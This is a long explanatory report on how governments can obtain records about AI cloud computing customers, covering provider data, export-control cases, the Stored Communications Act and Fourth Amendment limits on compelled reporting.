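# How governments can obtain information about AI cloud customers while limiting privacy intrusion and provider liability

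## What cloud providers know about AI customers and why governments want it

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and networking over the internet. Much AI development happens on their machines, since few developers can afford to build a data centre full of specialised AI chips. Customers usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies the basic computers and the customer runs its own software on them. Providers need to know whom to bill and for how much, so they keep records that show who is using large amounts of computing power. Governments, particularly the US government, want some of those records for national security. Customers object to the exposure, and providers can face lawsuits or fines for handing records over in some circumstances and for withholding them in others.

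Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants a thousand AI chips for three months. Its parent company, in Shenzhen, owns it through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The Singapore company rents the chips from a reseller, a firm that buys capacity from a large American provider and rents it to others. The provider has the reseller's name, bank details and tax number. It also knows the model and number of chips used, when they ran, almost to the minute, and roughly how much electricity they drew. It may have the internet addresses from which people logged in, though these could belong to a relay service in another country. The provider does not know that the Singapore company exists unless the reseller passes on the name, and even then it would have to investigate to find the parent in Shenzhen. It also does not know what the chips were computing, because it does not read its customers'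 files.

### Three layers of information

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compiled an inventory of what providers collect, working from the privacy policies of large and small companies and from conversations with providers. Sorted into three layers, it looks like this:

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
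| Account records | Names, billing address, card and bank details, identity documents, log-in times, internet (IP) addresses, device and language settings | Yes | Much of it |
| Usage data, from billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Usage data, from the cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the software runs, probably at a cost in speed |
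| Usage data, from inside each machine | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Customer content | Code, training data, model settings | Not normally | The provider has nothing to check |

Cloud providers routinely hold both account details and usage data for their customers. Usage data is more trustworthy, but nobody can identify a customer from it. Customers can't easily use more chip-hours than the provider's meter records, whereas they can open an account with a false name and somebody else's card.

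The line between usage data and content is less clear than it looks in the table. Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some of the finer measurements could expose details of the customer's data. Their inventory also relies largely on providers' own disclosures, and no major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for billing.

Cloud providers stay out of customer content partly because they promise to and partly because they have built systems that keep them out. Under their terms of service, the big companies do not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep their systems running or to comply with the law. The promise therefore does not protect data that a government can legally compel them to access. Encryption can protect data better, depending on who has the keys. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google encrypt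 stored data and let customers protect it further. Microsoft and Amazon customers can keep their own keys, in which case the provider stores files it cannot read.

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a chip is processing it, because the chip normally has to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing protects the data during processing by running the computation in a hardware-isolated environment that the cloud operator cannot look into. Amazon's maintenance staff, for example, can use only a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. A provider with these protections may have no readable customer data to hand over. But it still has account records and knows how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues list power draw and traffic between machines among the things it can also measure without privileged access to the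 software on those machines.

### What governments want the information for

Three security purposes come up repeatedly, and they call for different records.

In US policy on AI chips, the oldest reason for wanting customer information is to find restricted foreign users. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a Chinese company could use the chips remotely without owning them, and that US providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced computing. Operators then built data centres in neighbouring countries to supply computing power into China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US export rule of November 2026 now requires licences for some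 of this business. Whether a licence is required depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, even when access runs through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

For this purpose, a government mainly needs account records, especially ownership information, which is the part providers are worst placed to supply. Usage data helps officials ignore customers who rent too little computing power to matter.

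One obstacle is the shell company, a legal entity with little business of its own, which can hide the real owner from a provider behind an unremarkable address. Ordinary subsidiaries have the same effect. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, used to sort its revenue by customers' billing addresses. When it switched to the location of their headquarters in November 2025, an additional $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings turned out to belong to customers headquartered in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*. Those figures cover Nvidia's own customers, most of whom are not renting from a cloud, and Nvidia cautions that the headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ. Still, they suggest that a billing address is a poor guide to ownership.

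Resellers cause a separate difficulty because the provider's customer can be genuine without being the user. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on access to Amazon servers with restricted Nvidia chips through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. Verifying Yunda's papers would not have told the provider about the university. Reuters, which found the purchase in a Chinese tender document, identified at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted US technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that leasing such chips through the cloud was not prohibited at the time.

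Sometimes, though, a provider knows who its customer is but outsiders do not. Nscale, a British cloud company, rented 2,304 advanced Nvidia chips in Norway to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, in Tom's Hardware, the connection became public only when Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States and included its loan agreement with the financial group Macquarie as a supporting document. Macquarie had required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations". Nscale had also brought in a third party to investigate Spring and ByteDance. The lender therefore obtained by contract much of the information that governments have been trying to obtain by law. Spring also supplied $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue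 in 2025, and a provider that depends so heavily on one customer has little incentive to look for reasons to drop it.

Investigations of this kind are expensive. Heim and colleagues compare them to the checks that banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). They think such checks may be necessary when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity. The expense seems bearable for checks on the few customers renting enough chips to train a leading model, but much less so for checks on everyone else.

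Tracing cyberattacks requires information about more than the few customers who rent large amounts of computing power, because attackers rent servers too. An investigator who has traced hostile traffic to a provider's machine wants to know who was renting it at the time, how they paid and where they logged in from. Account records with accurate times can answer those questions at least partly. Chip counts are almost useless here. An attack may need only one cheap server, so a rule that applies above some amount of computing power would miss most of the relevant accounts. An investigator may later want content as well, such as stolen files left on the machine.

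The people an investigator most wants to find have the best reasons to lie when they sign up. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues, who limited their own proposal to the largest AI users, cite criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. That criticism is reasonable, but a false record can still help investigators if the attacker used the same card or email address elsewhere.

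The third purpose is noticing large training runs that a developer has not declared. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A provider can estimate from billing data whether a customer could have crossed such a line:

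operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × average utilisation

Heim and colleagues estimate the requirement at around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming the chips run at 34% of their peak performance. On the same assumptions, the Singapore company would need about fifteen years with its thousand chips. The company could be of real interest to export-control officials even if it is irrelevant to someone looking for undeclared training at this scale.

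The formula gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run on the rented chips. A customer that rented enough chips for one enormous run may have used them for hundreds of small experiments, or to answer users' queries. Telling these apart takes workload classification, which infers the type of job from signs such as power use and network traffic. A developer can also split a run between providers so that each sees only part of it. To detect this, someone has to establish that the accounts belong to the same owner, then add up their usage across providers. Identifying customers is therefore a problem even for this purpose, which seems to depend least on names. Large training runs already take place on rented chips. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays a Financial Times report that both companies train large language models on leased clusters in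 Singapore and Malaysia.

Usage data and a reliable customer name are enough to identify a large training run, but not to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. The January 2024 proposal called for providers to report foreign training runs for models whose capabilities could aid malicious cyber activity, and Lu objects that it did not specify how to determine those capabilities. A provider that took this duty seriously might have to examine customers' content instead of only counting chips.

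### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use

A 2025 case at Microsoft shows how much a provider can learn about a customer without examining its content. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this use. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that an earlier review had found no violation, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations.

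In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content. The records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

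The records could show who the customer was, which services it used and where some of the storage was, but not what was stored there. Microsoft's findings had not changed when it closed the matter in 2026, and The Decoder noted in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* that nobody had examined the data itself. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also invited the ministry to provide information showing that the ministry's use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

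The case probably makes account-level information look more useful than it usually is. Staff emails and internal documents go well beyond the account records and usage data that a provider holds on most customers, and a firm that signed up through a web form would leave no such trail. The customer's identity was also never in doubt, and the reviewers knew what they were looking for. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The earlier review, without those precise allegations, had found nothing. This is only one case, but it suggests that business records are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Microsoft also needed only enough evidence to stop serving a customer under its own terms, and a government seeking to punish someone would need more.

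### Privacy intrusion and provider liability

Any route by which such information reaches a government has two costs.

Privacy intrusion depends on whom a measure covers, what it reveals about them and what happens to the information afterwards. A reporting duty for customers capable of a 10²⁶-operation training run would affect few companies, whereas identity checks on every foreign account would affect many people who only want to host a website. Account records can expose individuals, and usage data can expose business plans, for example by showing a rival that a developer has just tripled its cluster. Content can expose the model itself and personal information in the training data. Later handling matters as much, because an agency that checks a name against a list and then deletes it intrudes less than one that keeps the name for ten years and shares it. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting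 this intrusion by giving regulators high-level usage figures on request and keeping more detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them.

Provider liability is the provider's exposure to lawsuits, fines and other penalties. Customers can sue for breach of contract or of a privacy law if a provider discloses their information, and courts punish companies that defy valid orders to disclose it. Failing to provide information can also have commercial consequences. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 export rule, a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information about its customers is a warning sign that its chip supplier has to resolve.

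A provider can also be liable if it serves a customer that it knew, or should have known, was forbidden. Nscale's loan terms added to this risk, because overlooking a suspicious configuration could cause it trouble with its lender as well as with a regulator. Watching customers more closely helps protect a provider, but it also creates more records for others to demand and makes it harder for the provider to claim later that it did not know.

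## The Stored Communications Act and its limits on disclosure

A US cloud provider that wants to tell the government about a customer must first consider the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 privacy statute in sections 2701 to 2713 of title 18 of the US Code. The Act places few limits on the information a provider can gather. Its first section makes it a crime to access a communications service without authorisation and obtain stored messages, with up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for commercial advantage. But *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, the chapter of the Code that contains the Act, exempts conduct that the provider itself authorises. A provider can therefore meter its chips and log its customers' sign-ins without committing this offence. The Act becomes a constraint when the provider passes the results to somebody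 else.

Section 2702 governs what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 governs what a government body can force it to disclose. Most of the other sections support these two by defining terms and covering customer notice and lawsuits. Section 2709 separately lets the government demand some records by national security letter.

### Which clouds the Act covers

The Act applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service carries messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, is "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. Renting out chips over the internet to anyone who can pay closely fits this definition. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) found that it very nearly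 matches the definition of IaaS in the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal. Salgado used to direct law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Act protects any customer of such a service, including a foreign one.

The Act limits disclosure by companies that provide services "to the public", but it does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether some computing providers are covered. A developer that trains on its own cluster provides computing to nobody else, so it can choose to tell the government about its own training runs. A company that builds a data centre and leases all of it to one developer under a negotiated contract is not obviously serving the public. A landlord that supplies floor space, power and cooling to a tenant with its own servers is not obviously covered either,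 because it provides neither storage nor processing.

It is harder to say whether an AI cloud serves the public when it sells large clusters to a handful of customers, each on its own terms. It probably does if it offers its chips to anyone, even in a year when one customer supplies most of its revenue, as ByteDance's subsidiary did at Nscale. A provider outside the Act can volunteer information without breaching it, though its contracts and other privacy laws may still restrict disclosure.

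### The ban on volunteering information

Section 2702 bars a covered provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's communications to anyone, unless an exception applies. For records about the customer, it bars disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which means an agency of the United States, a state or a local government.

Providers can therefore give records to private parties much more freely than to the government. A US cloud could give its lender the kind of usage reports that Macquarie required from Nscale, or give customer details to its chip supplier, without breaching the SCA. The ban binds only providers, so a lender or supplier that is not itself a provider could apparently pass the records on to an agency. But if a provider used a go-between for this purpose, its customer could argue that it had knowingly divulged the records to the government. A foreign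 ministry isn't a "governmental entity" under the statutory definition either, so the Act appears to protect records better against American agencies than against foreign ones.

*Chapter 121* (Combs, 2025) reproduces the full list of exceptions for records. The list is short, and three of the exceptions could matter to an AI cloud.

A provider may disclose records with the customer's "lawful consent", or where disclosure is necessarily incident to providing the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property. This second exception lets a provider give the police the account records of a customer who has paid with stolen cards or attacked its network. It is poorly suited to routine reports on customers who have not harmed the provider. A provider could argue that reporting protects its property from a fine for failing to report, but then any agency could avoid the ban on disclosure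 to the government by attaching a penalty to its demand.

The remaining exception covers emergencies in which the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A cloud provider that finds a customer attacking a hospital's systems could probably use it. The exception probably would not apply just because a customer starts a large training job, or because the president has declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which can last for years without putting any particular person in danger. A 2001 version of the exception required "immediate danger", but Congress dropped the word "immediate" in 2006 (U.S. Code, 2010). Critics of the Commerce proposal who say the test requires imminent danger therefore overstate it slightly, although the danger must still require disclosure "without delay".

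Under the Act, a provider that inadvertently comes across content may give it to law enforcement if it appears to concern a crime. There is no matching exception for customer records, so the provider would need another legal ground to reveal whose account it was.

### Subpoena, court order and warrant

When no exception applies, the government needs legal process. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* generally requires a stronger justification for more revealing information.

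A subpoena is the least demanding form of legal process under the SCA. A grand jury or trial court can issue one, and an agency can issue an administrative subpoena if another statute authorizes it. The SCA leaves the required level of suspicion to the law that authorizes the subpoena. A subpoena lets the government obtain a fixed list of items: the customer's name and address, session times and durations, the start date and types of service, any number or other "identity" attached to the account (including a "temporarily assigned network address"), and how the customer paid, including the card or bank account number.

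The government can seek a court order under section 2703(d) for other non-content records. The government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard requires more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if the request is unusually voluminous or complying would be an undue burden.

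With a warrant, the government can obtain all of a customer's data, including content. The Act also lets it obtain content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if it first notifies the customer, though it can sometimes delay that notice. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, treats content as requiring a warrant. This is stricter than the Act's wording, probably because the Constitution protects private communications.

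The government does not have to notify a customer whose records it obtains. It can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days without a judge's approval, and for another 90 days if it renews the request.

The ladder suits someone investigating a cyberattack, who has a crime and probably a suspect account, much better than it suits the other two purposes. An official who wants to know which companies are conducting large training runs is not investigating a crime, so they cannot get a section 2703(d) order or a warrant. They can use a subpoena only if another statute authorises it. Export-control officials are better placed when they suspect a deliberate violation, which can be criminal, but much of their work is finding out whether there are grounds for suspicion.

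### Where an AI customer's records fall

Congress wrote the subpoena list with telephone and internet accounts in mind, and it fits AI clouds imperfectly.

| Record | Lowest rung that probably reaches it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number | Subpoena | Little |
| Card or bank account number | Subpoena | The list does not mention amounts paid |
| Parent company and beneficial owners | Court order | "Identity" might stretch to cover them |
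| Log of IP addresses used to sign in | Subpoena or court order | BSA and CDT differ |
| Type of machine rented, dates of service | Subpoena | Little |
| Number of chips, chip-hours | Court order | Overlaps with "types of service" and "session times" |
| Power draw, volume of network traffic | Court order | Fine measurements might reveal content |
| Code, training data, model weights | Warrant | Whether every such file counts as a communication |

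BSA groups log-in IP addresses and their times with the basic details that a subpoena can obtain, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a non-profit that campaigns on digital privacy, thinks obtaining them may require a court order. The Act's phrase "temporarily assigned network address" fits the records of an internet service provider, which assigns addresses to its own subscribers. A cloud provider's log mostly contains addresses that other companies assigned, and a long log shows where the customer's staff have been working. CDT's reading seems safer for a cloud provider to follow.

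Chip-hours are uncertain for a similar reason. A subpoena can establish that a customer rented machines with a particular chip, when its service began, and perhaps when its sessions ran. But no item on the list of records available by subpoena clearly covers how many chips it used. According to BSA, officials need a court order to obtain the estimated number of operations in a training run and the run's dates, or a warrant if these reveal the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A total of chip-hours is unlikely to reveal that, but some of the finer measurements that Heim and colleagues warned about could. This suits AI oversight poorly, because officials can obtain a customer's bank account number more easily than the size of its cluster, which they need to know in order to ignore most customers.

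Anonymous totals may fall outside the ban. If a provider reports only that four customers used more than 10,000 chips last month, the record does not clearly pertain to any particular customer. This argument is weaker when fewer customers could fit the description.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, probably count as content. The Act covers material that computers create by processing communications received from the customer, and weights come from processing the customer's training data. Somebody could object that a file of numbers is not a communication, but a cautious provider would still wait for a warrant before disclosing them.

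### What a provider risks by disclosing

A customer can sue a provider that knowingly or intentionally violates the Act, within two years of when the customer discovered the violation or reasonably could have discovered it. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action* (2019), the court can award the customer's actual losses plus any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000. It can add legal costs, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful or intentional. A provider has a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a court order, grand jury subpoena or statutory authorisation.

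The $1,000 minimum applies to each successful claimant, so a provider that unlawfully reported 5,000 customers could owe $5 million before lawyers' fees if all of them sued and won. It is debatable whether a customer who lost nothing is "entitled to recover" the minimum. A single AI developer could recover more than all of those customers together if it proved that the disclosure had exposed its plans to a competitor. Customers can also sue the United States over wilful violations, with a minimum award of $10,000, once they have taken the claim to the agency concerned.

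### Standing reports and emergency powers

Under a standing reporting duty, a provider must give information to an agency without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The January 2024 proposal included such a duty. A provider that learned of certain foreign AI training runs would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, contact and payment details, and information about the run. Department of Commerce (2024) cited two executive orders as authority for the proposal, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as authority for those orders. IEEPA is a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

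Salgado and Litt argue that the SCA prohibits these reports. IaaS providers are remote computing services, so they cannot give an agency the customer information the reports would require without legal process or an exception. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. IEEPA is a statute, but under the ordinary rules of interpretation its general provisions do not displace the more specific ones that Congress enacted later in the SCA. The SCA has no exception for presidentially declared emergencies, though Congress could have written one.

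CDT reached the same conclusion in its comments on the proposal, finding that neither the consent exception nor the emergency exception applied. CCIA (2024), writing with ten other trade associations, asked Commerce to clarify whether and how the rule interacted with the SCA, and the US-China Business Council raised the same conflict. The agreement of these industry groups adds little weight because they represent companies that would rather not file reports. Litt's support is more telling because he spent years as a lawyer for the intelligence agencies.

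The government could argue that Congress directly authorised this reporting, because IEEPA allows the president to require reports about the transactions it covers, and that the SCA was never meant to remove that power. The SCA's history weakens this argument. Congress added the ban on giving records to the government to section 2702 in 2001 and revised the emergency exception five years later, without mentioning economic emergencies either time. The two laws can also operate together if Commerce uses legal process for providers the SCA covers and requires reports from those it does not. A court that can give effect to both statutes has little reason to let IEEPA, the older one, override the SCA, so the critics seem to have the better argument.

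Salgado and Litt observed that Commerce's proposal did not acknowledge the problem, and the department does not appear to have replied publicly since. A provider would have had to weigh one liability against the other. BSA notes that the proposed penalties for breaking the rule included civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. Given those penalties, many providers would probably have filed the report and risked liability to the customer.

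SIIA (2024), another software trade group, also objected that continuously logging customers' IP addresses would be illegal without a court order, because it would amount to using a pen register, a device or program that records the addressing details of communications. This objection looks weaker, because cloud providers already log these addresses for their own purposes, and CDT, which is concerned about surveillance, saw no conflict between the SCA and the proposal's record-keeping duties. CDT objected to those duties because they intruded on privacy.

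### Ways around the conflict

Adding consent to a provider's terms of service looks like the simplest fix. New York City tried something similar with home-sharing companies. Its ordinance required platforms to report on their hosts and to obtain each host's "lawful consent" to the disclosure, according to *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC’s Demands for Airbnb Customer Records* on Eric Goldman's blog. Airbnb sued, calling this blanket, advance consent an "end-run" around the legal limits on government (Airbnb, 2018). In January 2019 a federal judge suspended the ordinance on Fourth Amendment grounds. He also ruled that the companies' SCA claim did not meet the standard for a preliminary injunction, according to Data Protection Report (2019). Midpage, a legal research service, lists the consent clause among the arguments on that claim.

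This gives only a little encouragement to anyone drafting a consent clause, because the ruling was preliminary and the case settled before a final one. Law360's *Airbnb, Inc. v. The City of New York* records that the city agreed in June 2020 to revise the ordinance as part of the settlement.

The wording of the consent would matter too. *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Sorokin, 2019), from a similar case against Boston, quotes a privacy policy that let Airbnb disclose personal information to authorities where the law required or permitted it. A clause like that would be circular for a cloud provider, because the SCA permits the disclosure only if the customer has consented to it. A clause that named the agency, the records and the level of computing power that triggered a report would be more likely to count as valid consent. However, it might lead legitimate foreign developers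 to take their business elsewhere, and a front company could still easily consent in its own name.

Administrative subpoenas avoid the problem of consent. CDT recommends this kind of legal process, and Congress has given BIS, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, the power to issue subpoenas in its investigations. Subpoenas work well when officials already have a name, an account or an address, but are poorly suited to finding customers officials don't yet know about.

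An agency could try asking each large cloud provider every month for the names of all customers who use more than a set number of chips. The answers would reveal usage as well as names, which may be more than a subpoena can obtain. SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms* reports that the New York judge criticized the ordinance by comparing it to a similar practice, sending an identical subpoena to every booking service every month.

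CDT also suggests limiting standing reports to companies outside the SCA. That would remove the conflict but lose most of the information, since the Act most plainly covers the large public clouds. The reports might still cover some data centres that serve a single developer, which could be worthwhile if the largest training runs take place there.

BSA proposes that foreign customers report themselves once they use a set amount of computing power. The SCA would allow this because it restricts what providers disclose, not what customers say about their own activities. The provider would only check that the customer had filed its notice. This is the neatest fix that needs no change to the SCA, and it would suit an ordinary company with a compliance department. It works less well when a customer files nothing. The provider could refuse to serve that customer, but telling Commerce who had failed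 to file would disclose a customer record, which the SCA prohibits. A customer using a false identity could also file a false notice.

Congress could settle the statutory question by adding an exception to section 2702, as it has done before. One existing exception lets providers send customer records to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in connection with reports governed by another federal statute. Another, added in 2018, covers orders from foreign governments that have a suitable agreement with the United States. An exception for AI could name the receiving agency, set a threshold in chips or operations, and list the permitted fields, including the chip counts that a subpoena may not reach. Providers would then know what they could lawfully send, though they could still object under the Fourth Amendment, which is how Airbnb won its injunction in New York.

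## Constitutional limits on compelled reporting

Congress can amend the SCA, but any reporting law must satisfy the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and officials usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Customers can sometimes invoke this protection for information that a provider holds, and providers can invoke it for their own business records. Providers can also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak.

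### The third-party doctrine

The government's main answer to a customer's Fourth Amendment objection is the third-party doctrine, under which the amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to others. In United States v. Miller (1976), federal agents had subpoenaed a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had taken the risk that the banks would tell the government what he revealed to them. The banks' legal duty to keep such records made no difference, according to the case summary in Tax Notes. Smith v. Maryland (1979) extended this reasoning to the telephone numbers a subscriber dials, but not to what the callers say.

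Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave everyone's email open to the police. In United States v. Warshak (2010), investigators had obtained thousands of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit declined to apply the doctrine so strictly and held that the investigators needed a warrant, even though the SCA allowed them to use less demanding legal process. Lu explains that the court did not think terms allowing the provider to access his account made his expectation of privacy unreasonable.

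In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducted a search when it obtained seven days of records showing which towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court reasoned that these records revealed far more about a person's life than bank slips do, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them automatically and few people can manage without one. It left Miller and Smith in place and declined to consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Government lawyers would probably quote that reservation in defence of AI reporting.

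The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) narrowed the doctrine again. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant requiring Google to find phones that had been nearby. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June, six justices agreed that this was a search, although it covered only two hours of his movements and he had turned on Google's location service himself. Five of them joined the main opinion, by Justice Elena Kagan. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

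Kagan compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The case was not about documents, so the comparison isn't binding, but it is a strong sign that the Court would protect files in the cloud. She also wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how little protected information the government takes. An agency therefore could not defend examining a customer's training data on the grounds that it looked at only a sample.

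*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) reduces the decision to two questions: how sensitive the data is, and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that the majority had left the boundary unclear. He asked why phone locations deserve protection when bank records, which can also reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, do not.

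### Account records, usage data and content

The Fourth Amendment still does not protect most account records. A customer gives a cloud provider a card number so that the provider can charge the card. Chip-hours are similar, because both parties need the provider to count them. Chip-hour records amount to a purchase history, and Alito thought that even after *Chatrie* the police could obtain a person's Amazon purchases without a warrant. Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, also concluded that the Fourth Amendment probably does not cover usage logs and records of computing power purchased. These records can be commercially sensitive, but in the phone cases the Supreme Court was concerned with visits to doctors, homes and political meetings.

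The constitutional status of log-in IP addresses is less certain. Lu notes that several appeals courts have found no expectation of privacy in an IP address. One of them stressed that users must act to generate one, whereas a phone contacts cell towers by itself. That distinction is weaker after *Chatrie*, where the government made much the same argument about Google's location service and the majority answered that almost everything people do on a phone requires some affirmative act. A year of log-ins from a phone could show where an engineer lives and travels. The engineer would have to raise the objection, though, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and an employer can't assert them for an employee.

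The government's power to require detailed measurements from inside the machines, such as memory use, is also debatable, because customers do not rent chips in order to share that information with the provider. The nearest precedent may be a 2018 appeals court ruling on electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, where the city's utility recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search because the readings revealed what people were doing indoors, but found it reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone. A data centre has much less protection than a home, so power readings that show only a cluster's size should be safe to report, but readings detailed enough to reveal the customer's data would be harder to defend.

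Content is the clearest case for protection. Lu gives considerable weight to encryption, comparing it to a lock on a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign language, which gives the writer no constitutional right to stop the police from translating it. This dispute matters less than it once did because the emails in Warshak were protected without any special encryption, and Kagan did not make encryption a condition for protection either.

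A customer might still give up this protection by agreeing to a provider's terms of service. One court held that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his folders, while others have required clearer notice or found that the terms left privacy rights intact. Lu found nothing in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google saying that they would monitor cloud customers' content for law enforcement. A provider that added such a clause might weaken its customers' claim to this protection.

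Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would ask whether the data is the customer's property. He noted that Google's agreement called the location data the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it. An AI developer can likewise delete its model weights but not the provider's billing records. His approach therefore seems to draw the line in roughly the same place.

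National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* argues that businesses as well as individuals now have stronger grounds to resist such requests. That is probably right for stored files, but companies have a weaker claim to keep the scale of their operations secret. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, and that an agency may require reports from them if it has the authority, asks for something reasonably definite and needs the information for a relevant purpose.

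### Bank reports and hotel registers

California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974) is the best precedent for requiring cloud providers to report regularly on their AI customers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep customer records, and regulations under the act required them to report cash transactions above $10,000. According to Justia's case summary, the challengers argued that a bank forced to keep records acts as a government agent and so seizes its customers' records. A lower court had upheld the record-keeping and the reports on foreign transactions but blocked the reports on domestic ones.

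The Supreme Court rejected the challenge to all three. It held that keeping a record was not a seizure, because officials still needed legal process to see it. The banks also could not object to the domestic reports on their own behalf, because they were parties to the transactions and the information was limited and relevant. A rule requiring cloud providers to report customers above a set number of chips would be much like the domestic reporting rule, since the provider is a party to the rental and the rule can limit the report to a short list of facts. The case also suggests that the government may require a provider to collect ownership details it does not collect now.

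The Court did not decide in Shultz whether the domestic reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000. It resolved much of that question two years later in Miller. But two of the six justices in the Shultz majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. A monthly report on every cloud account would be such an extension.

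City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) shows how a provider could resist a demand for customer records even if its customers could not. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule for violating the rights of the hotels rather than those of their guests, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

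The review can be modest. An officer could serve an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and a hotel that objected could ask an administrative judge to cancel it. The city could still require hotels to keep the registers. The Court recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but refused to extend it to hotels. Cloud computing would be difficult to fit into that group, although export-control officials might argue that providers renting out restricted chips belong in it.

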